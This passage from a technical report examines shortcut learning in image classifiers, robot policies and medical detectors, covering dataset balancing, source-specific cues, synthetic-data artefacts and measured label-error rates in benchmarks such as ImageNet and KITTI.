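The first cancer detector is the most worrying case. It classified 99% of validation images correctly, and both its training and validation data contained cancerous and healthy tissue from both hospitals. But it had largely learned to tell the hospitals apart, so it scored only 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size and was wrong nine times out of ten in its worst group.

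A validation group of two images could hardly have revealed this, because a model that is right only half the time on such images has a one in four chance of getting both right. Delzer and Bender found that such small groups also made validation scores unreliable for choosing between corrected models.

These networks started from random weights, whereas the Waterbirds networks had already learned general visual features, so the results are worse than a developer with a good pretrained model should expect. The researchers also acknowledge that they probably weakened the balanced retraining by reusing images the network had already seen in training, which they did to give every correction method the same data. Even so, the results with eight images per group were erratic, ranging from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 38.

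### Equal numbers of men and women

If unequal groups cause the problem, a developer might try to collect equal ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using models that named the objects in COCO photographs of people and the activities in imSitu ones. In imSitu, women appear cooking twice as often as men, but a model trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. Wang and colleagues call this exaggeration bias amplification.

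To measure bias amplification, the researchers trained a separate network to predict whether a photograph showed a man or a woman from the model's outputs alone. They trained another to predict this from the true labels, after randomly corrupting those labels until they were only as accurate as the model. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to gender, the two networks should be about equally accurate. Bias amplification is the first network's accuracy minus the second's.

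Wang and colleagues then discarded images until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women.

| How often the network guesses gender correctly | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| From labels corrupted to the model's accuracy | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
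| From the model's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Bias amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

After balancing, the labels predicted gender little better than chance, as intended. But the model's outputs still predicted it well above chance, and bias amplification hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on features that nobody had labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking scenes. A model could learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women. Balancing would have to cover children and every other feature of this kind, but COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object.

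The experiment has limits as evidence about safety. It measures whether outputs reveal gender, not whether the model makes more errors for one gender. Some of the measured amplification could also arise because the network given the model's outputs received continuous scores, which carry more information than the yes-or-no labels given to the other network. Balancing COCO also left only 27% of the images, which made the model less accurate. Still, the results show that a model's outputs can depend on a listed attribute even when the counts for that attribute are equal.

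### Why a balanced dataset can keep a shortcut

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) explains such failures with causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. One graph has a label, a known cue and an unrecorded cue, each with an arrow to its own part of the image. Hidden common causes link the three, just as road layout might affect where stop signs, white lines and junctions appear.

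Balancing gives each image a weight equal to P(label) × P(cue) / P(label, cue). The weight is how common the pairing would be if the label and the cue were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. The following example applies the formula to 1,000 images, half of which show stop signs. The white line goes with the label 95% of the time. A junction is visible behind 80% of the stop signs and 20% of the other signs, whether or not there is a line.

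| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted total | Weighted total with a junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, line | 475 | 0.526 | 250 | 200 |
| Stop sign, no line | 25 | 10 | 250 | 200 |
| Other sign, line | 25 | 10 | 250 | 50 |
| Other sign, no line | 475 | 0.526 | 250 | 50 |

After weighting, the line is equally common with both labels and no longer helps the model. The junction still appears with 400 of 500 stop signs and 100 of 500 other signs, as before. In Alavi's linear model, the line would now contribute nothing and the junction would contribute ln 4, or 1.39. The weights change the size of each group but not its contents, so any other cue that predicts the label within the groups still predicts it after weighting. When the second cue is also linked to the first, as in the graph, balancing may strengthen or weaken the second cue's link with the label, but isn't guaranteed to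 remove it.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that a network had to sort into small and large numbers. Red or blue noise at the top of each image served as the known cue. When this was the only cue, balancing it raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6% on test images where colour and label were unrelated, and the researchers could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal representation. When they added a green cross at the top left or top right as a second cue and balanced only the colour, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%.

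Balancing can also fail with a single cue if the label affects how the cue looks. In another version of the digit task, the noise was one colour when the label and the recorded factor both took their first value, and another colour otherwise. Even with the label and the factor perfectly balanced, the first colour appeared only with one class of digit, so a model could still use it to predict the class. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% on test images without this dependence. A similar problem could arise on the road if one kind of sign had a coating that looked different in rain, and the model learned the appearance of the wet coating instead of the sign.

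Balancing the data helped only partly in a case with natural photographs. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to detect blond hair in pictures of celebrities, where about half of the women but only 7% of the men are blond. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and adding general pretraining raised it to 72.6%, still well below the overall accuracy of 87.4%. After further tests, they suspect that the networks also used another cue, but they could not identify one.

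### Balancing a cue that the developer knows about

Balancing helped substantially in many of the same experiments. When Sagawa and colleagues drew training images from every group with equal probability, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on a version of the blond-hair task. Average accuracy fell by about two points. Roder and Schweighofer retrained only the last layer on balanced data and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 90.7%. Dharmasiri and colleagues note that simple balancing is competitive with other ways of protecting small groups when the developer has group labels.

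Medical images provide similar evidence. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained models on three tasks in which a cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. In chest X-rays, the models had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the patient's sex. In eye scans, they had to detect drusen (deposits under the retina), and the cue was an artificial image filter. The third task used digits, and the cue was stroke thickness. In the hardest test, 95% of the images had the pairings that were rare in training.

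Müller and Berens rebalanced the data by repeating images from the rare groups. They also tried several forms of disentanglement, which divides a network's internal representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for the cue, and penalises statistical dependence between them. The best combination used distance correlation as the penalty. The table gives each model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one (50% is chance). It also shows how often a simple classifier could identify the cue from the part of the network meant for the diagnosis (50% is ideal).

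| | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, rebalanced | AUROC, both methods | Cue readable, ordinary | Cue readable, rebalanced | Cue readable, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 88% | 97% | 98% | 80% | 84% | 52% |
| Chest X-rays | 46% | 84% | 85% | 85% | 67% | 54% |
| Eye scans | 74% | 90% | 98% | 84% | 80% | 55% |

Rebalancing accounted for most of the improvement. On the X-rays, it raised the model from slightly below chance to 84%, and disentanglement then added one point, well within the variation between training runs. Disentanglement added more on the eye scans, where the combined method was also much more consistent. Some combinations did worse than rebalancing alone, including one that trained the network to hide the cue from a second classifier and reached only 72% on the X-rays.

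The last three columns point to a remaining weakness. After rebalancing, the digit and eye-scan models performed much better but still encoded the cue in the part of the network that makes the main decision. That a classifier can recover the cue does not mean it affects the decision, and the high scores suggest that it had little effect here. But retraining on new, unbalanced data could make the models use the cue again, and test scores alone did not show that it was still there.

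### What separates the successes from the failures

In the clearest successes, the developer had identified the cue and recorded it for every image, and the experimenters had left no other strong cue in the data. Waterbirds and the digits with coloured noise were built this way. The digits with a green cross differ from the other coloured digits only in having a second, unrecorded cue, which undid much of the benefit.

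Balancing also needs enough different images in the rare groups. Giving an image ten times the weight, or repeating it ten times, adds no new examples of a stop sign without a line, and a large network can memorise the few it has. That may be why the follicle model, with 93 images in its smallest group, gained 23 points while several models with eight images per rare group gained almost nothing. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

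Equal sampling can fail even when the smallest group is larger. Sagawa and colleagues also tried it on MultiNLI, a language task in which a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The cue was words such as "never", which often appear in contradictions. The smallest group had 1,521 examples, 27 times as many as in Waterbirds, yet equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. Training seems to have overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

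The network must also have learned the core feature in a form it can use separately from the cue, which the network in Alavi's cat and dog experiment had not. Schrouff and colleagues make the same point about balancing in general, and suggest this is why some of balancing's successes depend on pretraining with large datasets.

A developer can count the images in each group and use a pretrained network. Ruling out a second cue is much harder, because an ordinary test set is likely to contain it too. In the experiment with the green cross, the model scored 76.9% on new images balanced like its training data. Its accuracy fell to 64.7% only when the researchers, who knew about the cross, broke its link with the label.

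## Can filling a coverage gap create a new shortcut?

A cell in a coverage table is often empty because the original camera or hospital has no images for it. Developers then fill it with images from another archive, another country or an image generator. These images differ from the rest of the data in contrast, sharpness, framing and many other ways. If most of them share a label, those differences predict the label, and the source becomes a spurious cue.

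### Positives from one source, negatives from another

Filling a coverage gap created new shortcuts on a large scale in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many research groups wanted to detect the disease in chest X-rays, but images of infected patients were scarce. Several groups collected positive images from scientific papers and websites and combined them with negative images from hospital archives. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind, with 408 positive images from an online collection and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

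A standard network trained on these images reached an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Chance is 0.5, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues then trained on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. The AUROC was 0.995 on images from the same sources and 0.70 on the other dataset. But the Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the positives and negatives covered different periods.

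To find the cues, the researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced the network and trained a second system to make negative images look positive and vice versa. Both methods sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The maps picked out arrows from published figures, image edges and shoulder position as well. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about a one-in-a-million chance to about an even one. Only four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had a larger effect. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, so the network still classified it as positive.

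In a later version of the study, the researchers removed the markers by cropping each image to its central 75% and retrained the network, but it did no better at new hospitals. They suspect that the network switched to other cues, which can happen when a developer neutralises one of several cues available to a model.

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut, because the test exposes a cue only if the cue's link with the label doesn't hold there. In both of their datasets, a higher proportion of men than of women had COVID-19, and networks of the same design could identify a patient's sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals. Some differences in patient positioning also carried over. Part of the 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts, and the researchers conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from signs of disease. They did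 not measure how much of the 0.76 was due to shortcuts, so that conclusion is partly a judgement.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared two training sets of similar size. One was COVIDx, a widely used public dataset. The other, from Henry Ford Health in the United States, had positives and negatives from the same hospitals over the same eight months. The table gives each model's AUROC.

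| Training data | New images from the same source | Wisconsin | Spain | Several US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who saw only the first column would have picked the wrong model. The Henry Ford score looks mediocre, but it is a fair estimate of performance elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the difference to contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment and how its software processes images. They took normal X-rays from before the pandemic, altered the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to recognise the alteration. These networks had never seen a case of COVID-19, but they separated the positives in COVIDx from the negatives with an AUROC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On the Wisconsin, Spanish and multi-institution datasets,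 they scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Contrast and sharpness cannot simply be cropped out like a letter in the corner, because signs of disease also appear as differences in contrast.

### More cancers and a worse detector

In the COVID-19 datasets, the source and the label matched completely. More commonly, a developer already has a suitable dataset and wants more examples of a rare class. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues studied this situation in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), using 5,997 exams from the breast screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador, very few of which were suspicious. They took a network already trained on mammograms, kept it fixed and trained only a final layer to separate suspicious exams from normal ones.

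The researchers then added abnormal cases from two public collections, one of Chinese digital mammograms and one of scanned film. All the normal exams and the test set still came from Newfoundland and Labrador. Sensitivity is the share of suspicious images the model flags, and specificity is the share of normal images it does not flag.

| Training data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
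| Local exams only | 0.737 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| With Chinese digital positives | 0.644 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| With scanned-film positives | 0.640 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| With both | 0.620 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Adding both collections raised the share of missed suspicious images from 34% to 47%. The researchers had scaled, cropped and oriented every image in the same way, but when they trained the final layer to identify the source dataset instead of the diagnosis, it reached an AUROC of 0.9998 and was right at least 98.8% of the time for each source. In the enlarged training set, every image from outside the programme was abnormal, so this easily recognised source could also help predict the diagnosis.

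Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the extra data pushed the model towards detecting the source of an image, but one of their results suggests that this is not the whole explanation. When they tested the models on sets that included outside positives, the scores were only 0.648 to 0.653. A model that relied heavily on the source would have scored high, because it would have ranked almost all of the outside positives above the local normal exams. The outside collections also contain more clearly visible tumours than a screening programme usually finds, so they may have trained the model to detect the wrong kind of abnormality. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it covers only one fixed network and one screening programme. It does show that adding hundreds of genuine, correctly diagnosed cases to a class with few examples can make a detector worse at its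 intended job.

### A million robot episodes in separate pieces

A very large dataset can have the same weakness if it combines many small ones. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. Developers use it to train policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Different laboratories recorded its parts, each with its own rooms, robots, cameras and tasks. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one part.

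In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon and can tasks come from different parts of the collection. The researchers attribute the mistake to the policies relying on how the scene looked instead of on the instruction.

Xing and colleagues explain the problem with a formula for the link between two variables. Let u be something that should determine the action, such as the instruction, and v something that should not, such as the camera viewpoint. Entropy, H, measures a variable's variety in bits. A single option has 0 bits, two equally common options have 1, and four equally common options have 2. Mutual information, I(u,v), is the number of bits of information that knowing one variable gives about the other. The link is 2I(u,v)/(H(u) + H(v)), which is 0 if the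 variables are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose a dataset has two equally large sub-datasets that share no instructions or viewpoints, and that instructions and viewpoints vary independently within each one. The viewpoint is then enough to identify an episode's sub-dataset, but gives no further information about its instruction, so I(u,v) is exactly 1 bit. Let C be the sum of the instruction and viewpoint entropies within each sub-dataset, four numbers in all. H(u) is 1 bit for the choice of sub-dataset plus the average instruction entropy within the two, and H(v) is the same for viewpoints. Their sum is 2 + C/2, so the link, 2I(u,v)/(H(u) + H(v)), is 2/(2 + C/2), or 4/(C + 4).

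If each sub-dataset has one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1. A policy could follow the viewpoint, ignore the instruction and still fit the training data perfectly. If each has two equally common instructions and two equally common viewpoints, C is 4 and the link is 0.5. Lowering the link to 0.1 would require C = 36, for example with 512 equally common instructions and 512 equally common viewpoints in each sub-dataset. More variety weakens the link, but however large C becomes, the viewpoint still provides 1 bit of information about the instruction.

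Overlap between sub-datasets can remove that bit. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound of (4 − K)/(C + 4 − K) on the link, where K rises from 0, when the sub-datasets share nothing, to 4, when every instruction and viewpoint occurs in both. The bound is too optimistic because it falls to zero even if some instructions or viewpoints are rare in one sub-dataset. Suppose one sub-dataset uses the first instruction 95% of the time and the first viewpoint 95% of the time, and the other uses the second instruction and the second viewpoint 95% of the time each. Every combination occurs in both, so K is 4, but the instruction and viewpoint still match in 90.5% of all episodes and the link is about 0.55. Sub-datasets need to contain the same instructions and viewpoints in similar proportions, which a table of filled cells does not show.

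### What the robots did

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in simulation. They trained three kinds of policy on data that paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, then tested them with the pairings swapped. When each range was narrow or the two were far apart, the policies relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. All three sometimes succeeded when the ranges were wider or closer together. Using more object positions reduced reliance on the viewpoint in the two policies that received written instructions, but not in the one that used only images.

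More variety could also do harm. In one experiment, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, which a coverage report would have recorded as an increase in coverage, but they gave each task its own viewpoint. One policy's success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the data now consisted of ten isolated groups instead of two.

The real-robot experiment used π0, a policy already trained on a large amount of robot data. The researchers trained it further on one instruction filmed from camera A and a different instruction filmed from camera B. When they gave the second instruction with camera A, the robot carried out the first. It succeeded in 20% of trials with such swapped pairings.

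| Training data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two instructions, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The result with the third object, which had its own instruction, is the most useful for anyone planning a dataset. The researchers filmed this object from both cameras, which gave the policy examples in which the viewpoint did not determine the task. They did not film either of the two missing pairings they tested. This was a small experiment with one robot arm, and Xing and colleagues do not identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection.

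### Synthetic images in the rare groups

The generated camera views helped the robot, but synthetic images can also introduce a new cue. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) examines the common practice of generating images for rare groups until all groups are the same size. It proves that if a label is correlated with a condition in the original data, then no matter which synthetic images are added, the label will still depend statistically on the combination of that condition and whether an image is real or synthetic.

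Waterbirds provides a worked example. Its largest group has 3,498 images, so a developer could generate enough images to bring the other three groups up to that number. The training data would then look like this:

| Background and source | Landbirds | Waterbirds | More common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, real | 3,498 | 56 | Landbird (98%) |
| Land, synthetic | 0 | 3,442 | Waterbird (100%) |
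| Water, real | 184 | 1,057 | Waterbird (85%) |
| Water, synthetic | 3,314 | 2,441 | Landbird (58%) |

Across the whole dataset, each background now appears equally often with each bird, so the background alone predicts the label no better than chance. But a model could classify 81% of the training images correctly from only the background and the traces left by the generator. On real photographs, where those traces are absent, it would again label every bird on water a waterbird.

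Qraitem and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on real photographs from SpuCo Animals, a benchmark of birds on land or water and of large and small dogs indoors or outdoors. Training on only the real images gave 30.6%. Adding synthetic images until the groups were equal in size raised this to 59.5%, and adding a separate balanced synthetic set raised it to 48.9%. Filling the rare groups helped a great deal, even with the new cue. The best result, 72.6%, came from training first on balanced synthetic images and then on real ones, so the model never trained on a mixture of the two. Reversing the two stages gave 59.6%.

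The researchers also mapped which parts of each image influenced the models. Some of the generated dogs had three toes on a paw instead of four, and the models trained on mixed data used the malformed feet to classify these dogs.

That study used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old generator. Newer generators leave fewer visible flaws but can still leave a measurable signature. Zhang and colleagues' contrast network separated realistic synthetic chest X-rays from real ones about 95% of the time. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) still lists generator artefacts among the spurious cues that models learn. Its method records which pixels belong to the original object and penalises the model for being sensitive to the others. This should reduce reliance on an artificial background, but it requires the generator to leave the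 object unchanged.

Methods that edit the object instead of its surroundings keep the original background, along with any cues in it. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) points out this weakness and generates new backgrounds instead. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) cites evidence that generated examples of people can be "caricatures" of a minority group. A cell full of such images would count as covered but contain little of the real group's variation.

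Researchers still fill gaps this way. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, September 2026) uses clustering to find underrepresented parts of a dataset and generates images for them. It also retrains the final layer on a balanced set of only synthetic images. Within that set, the model cannot use traces of the generator to tell real images from synthetic ones, though the earlier stage of training still mixes the two.

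### Synthetic rain on stop signs

Hawkins reports no shortcut from the synthetic rain in the BSI team's images, so the failure described below is only a possibility, but a reviewer would want to rule it out.

Suppose each of the 43 sign classes has 30 images in real heavy rain. Because missed stop signs are the most dangerous error, the team generates another 270 rainy images, all of stop signs. The coverage table now shows heavy rain for every class, with the most images for stop signs. But every image with synthetic rain shows a stop sign, and 90% of the rainy stop signs have synthetic rain. If the generator draws streaks with a recognisable texture, the detector can learn to identify stop signs partly from the streaks. Real rain lacks that texture, so the detector would lose this evidence on the road. It would still score highly on a test set made with the same generator, because those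 images would contain the same streaks.

Adding synthetic rain to the same proportion of images in every class would stop the rain's texture from predicting the class. Testing whether the detector works in real rain would still require photographs of real rain. The requirement for equal numbers of each sign creates a similar risk. If a developer adds photographs from a different camera to reach the required number for a rare wildlife sign, the detector could learn to use that camera's characteristics as a cue for the sign.

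### Collecting data without adding a cue

Most importantly, every source should supply every class in similar proportions. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. The later version of their X-ray study supports this. Training on Spanish positives and negatives from the same hospitals and period gave an AUROC of 0.80 on outside images, compared with 0.70 for training on the earlier Spanish dataset, which was about twenty times larger. If a source cannot supply every combination, the sources can be connected by a few conditions recorded at all of them, as the third object did for the robot.

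A developer can check this rule by adding the source to the coverage table as an attribute, with each camera, hospital and generator as a value. The table should give the number of images in each cell, not just whether it is filled.

Conditions within each source should also vary, and they should vary independently. If a team photographs stop signs only in the morning and speed-limit signs only in the afternoon, its data covers two times of day, but a model could use the time of day as a cue to the type of sign. When a team cannot properly vary less important factors, such as the type of camera, Xing and colleagues advise keeping them the same across sources.

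Finally, the developer should process every class in the same way, including when generating images. If stop signs go through a rain generator, so should the other signs, even those that already have enough rainy images. Identical processing cannot replace overlap, because it does not by itself hide the source, as the mammograms showed. Training methods that teach a model to ignore the source cannot make up for a complete lack of overlap either. When every positive comes from one place and every negative from another, as in the first COVID-19 dataset, removing all information about the source would also remove the information needed for the diagnosis.

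## How many labels are wrong in the datasets used as evidence?

A coverage table counts images by their labels and tags, so it is only as accurate as those labels and tags. Researchers have measured how often they are wrong, mostly in public datasets, and the estimates have risen as the checks have become more thorough.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) provides the usual baseline, drawn from the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm called confident learning compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged the labels most likely to be wrong. Crowd workers reviewed the flagged examples and judged 51% of them to be errors. That gave an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten test sets, and at least 6% for the ImageNet validation set.

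These are minimums, because nobody reviewed the examples that the algorithm did not flag. On ImageNet, the workers reviewed 5,440 of the 50,000 images, so this method could not have found an error rate above 10.9% even if every flagged label had been wrong.

### Checking every image in ImageNet

In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues in Prague reported a rate above that ceiling. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set from scratch and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect.

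| What the new annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid classes, none of them the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any of the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |

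The last three rows make up the 12%. Altogether, 33.3% of the images have several valid classes. An original label that matches one of those classes is correct but incomplete, so only 57.4% of the images have a label that is the single right answer.

The Prague team found a higher rate partly because it looked at every image, but it also asked a different question. The creators of ImageNet found most images by searching for a class name, then asked crowd workers whether the name fitted each image. A worker who sees a photograph of a similar snake with the name "Saharan horned viper" has little reason to say no. The Prague team's seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, studying the images in each class and writing a definition of it before labelling anything. They then drew a box around each object, with suggestions from two computer vision models. For one photograph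 labelled as the viper, a reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder.

The share of images found to have several valid classes depends heavily on how closely annotators look. Four earlier estimates, some covering only part of the validation set, range from 11.0% to 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every visible object, but found that the labels then depended on how far each annotator zoomed in. They changed the rule to ask only for objects that stand out on first viewing.

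The 12% also depends partly on judgement. When a class name didn't describe the images in its class, the team preferred to rename the class rather than reject the images, which lowers the error rate. The annotators were not experts on animal species, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with the trained annotators, they accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. The team was still checking the whole set a second time when it published these results.

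### Test sets built from ImageNet

Other test sets use ImageNet's classes, often to check whether a model can handle unusual images. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in six of these sets without relabelling the images. They selected the images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, these shared answers differed from the corrected labels 2% to 5% of the time, depending on the classes included. On the six test sets, they differed from the recorded labels more often, and the team attributes the excess to label errors.

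| Test set | Shared answers that contradict ImageNet's corrected labels | Shared answers that contradict this set's labels | Estimated minimum of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 4.7% | 11.2% | 436 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that models find hard) | 2.6% | 14.8% | 433 of 7,500 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 3.0% | 5.0% | 456 of 30,000 |
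| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.7% | 13.4% | 2,861 of 50,889 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 5.3% | 9.0% | 436 of 18,574 |
| CounterAnimal (animals on unusual backgrounds) | 2.0% | 4.8% | 293 of 13,334 |

The rates of contradiction are 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as on ImageNet, and the team concludes that the derived sets amplify ImageNet's errors. The figures don't quite support this, because the comparison uses ImageNet's corrected labels, not its original ones. The estimated minimum share of wrong labels ranges from 1.5% to 5.8% across the derived sets, below ImageNet's 12%. The estimates also assume that the two models are as accurate on the derived sets as on ImageNet. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because they fool classifiers, so the two models may sometimes have agreed on a wrong answer. But if the estimates are roughly right, at least 2% of images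 are mislabeled even in CounterAnimal, which tests whether models rely on backgrounds as a shortcut.

### Objects that nobody marked

In driving data, a label is usually a box and a class. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) counted missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes in two datasets of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC.

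The team paid for 5,000 hours of annotation and split the work into small tasks. For each class, three annotators in turn put a dot on anything that might belong to it. Others drew a tight box around each dotted object, and at least 11 people voted on its class. Experts removed duplicates and searched for objects that everyone had missed. After correcting for people's tendency to accept the class suggested to them, the team kept a box if one class had more than half of the votes. For Cityscapes' training images, annotators only added objects to the original labels.

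Three experts also searched a sample of 500 or 600 images from each dataset and counted the visible objects missing from the old and new labels.

| Dataset | Original boxes | New boxes | Increase | Visible objects missing from original labels | Visible objects missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
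| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a similar increase from a separate effort on KITTI. Its researchers corrected 97 images by hand, which raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955, an increase of 68.7%. They added 430 boxes, removed 41 and adjusted most of the rest.

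The COCO figures are hard to reconcile, because if the original labels missed only 13.1% of the objects, adding the missing ones should have increased the number of labels by about 15%, not 40%. The experts counted about 7.8 objects per image, while the new labels have about 10.3, so the experts probably counted fewer of the objects in crowded groups. Much of the increase came from these groups, because COCO's original annotators could draw one box around a bowl of carrots or a shelf of books, while the new annotators boxed each item. The number of labeled carrots, for example, rose from 371 to 2,039.

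The new labels have errors too. Penquitt and colleagues reviewed 3,057 COCO boxes that appeared only in the original labels and accepted two thirds as real objects that the new annotation had missed. The number of labelled stop signs in COCO's validation images fell from 75 to 52. The team attributes the drop to ambiguous cases and inconsistent criteria, so some of the 23 missing signs may well be real.

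### When a missing box counts as an error

KITTI's original annotators marked some parts of the images as "don't care" regions and deliberately left the objects there unlabelled, so under KITTI's rules those objects are not label errors. The count also depends on the minimum object size and how strongly the voters must agree about each object. The table starts with the broadest definition and adds one restriction per row.

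| KITTI objects included | Missing boxes | Relative to original boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All objects with at least 50% of the vote | 22,710 | 57.4% |
| Only outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 16.8% |
| Also at least 25 pixels tall | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| Also at least 40 pixels tall | 545 | 1.4% |
| Also with at least 80% of the vote | 397 | 1.0% |

In their main results, Penquitt and colleagues use a strict definition that requires 40 pixels and 80% of the vote but includes the "don't care" regions. It gives 961 missing boxes, or 2.4% of the original number. The same annotation work can therefore give a rate of 57.4%, 2.4% or 1.0%, depending on the definition.

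The choice of definition also changes which kind of error is most common. Under the broadest definition, KITTI has 22,710 missing boxes, 7,167 misplaced boxes and 1,026 with the wrong class. Under the strict definition, it has 2,174 misplaced boxes, 961 missing boxes and 479 with the wrong class. A box counts as misplaced if the area it shares with the correct box is between 10% and 50% of the total area the two boxes cover.

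Leaving out tiny or disputed objects is reasonable when comparing detectors, but a safety argument should decide which objects count by what the car must see. An object's height in pixels is roughly the camera's focal length, about 720 pixels for KITTI, multiplied by the object's real height and divided by its distance. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall therefore falls below 40 pixels beyond about 31 metres, and below 25 pixels beyond about 49. Hawkins's detector must find stop signs up to 80 metres away. At that distance, a 75-centimetre sign would be about 7 pixels tall in KITTI's images, so even the 25-pixel limit would exclude it. A developer who reported a 1% error rate using these limits would be leaving out many of the objects that the safety requirement covers.

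### Pedestrians, moving cars and a hidden motorcycle

Many of the same researchers had earlier examined pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) collected an average of 48 answers about whether each possible pedestrian was a real human and what the person was doing. The original labels contained 896 pedestrians and missed between 42 and 683 others, depending on the definition of a pedestrian.

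The study's main estimate is that at least 18% of pedestrians had no box or a badly placed one, and its broadest definition gives 49%. The 18% covers only pedestrians who were at least 25 pixels tall, outside the "don't care" regions and at least 80% likely to be pedestrians. For the larger, clearly recognisable pedestrians at least 40 pixels tall, the study's counts still give 13%, so 18% is not quite a minimum.

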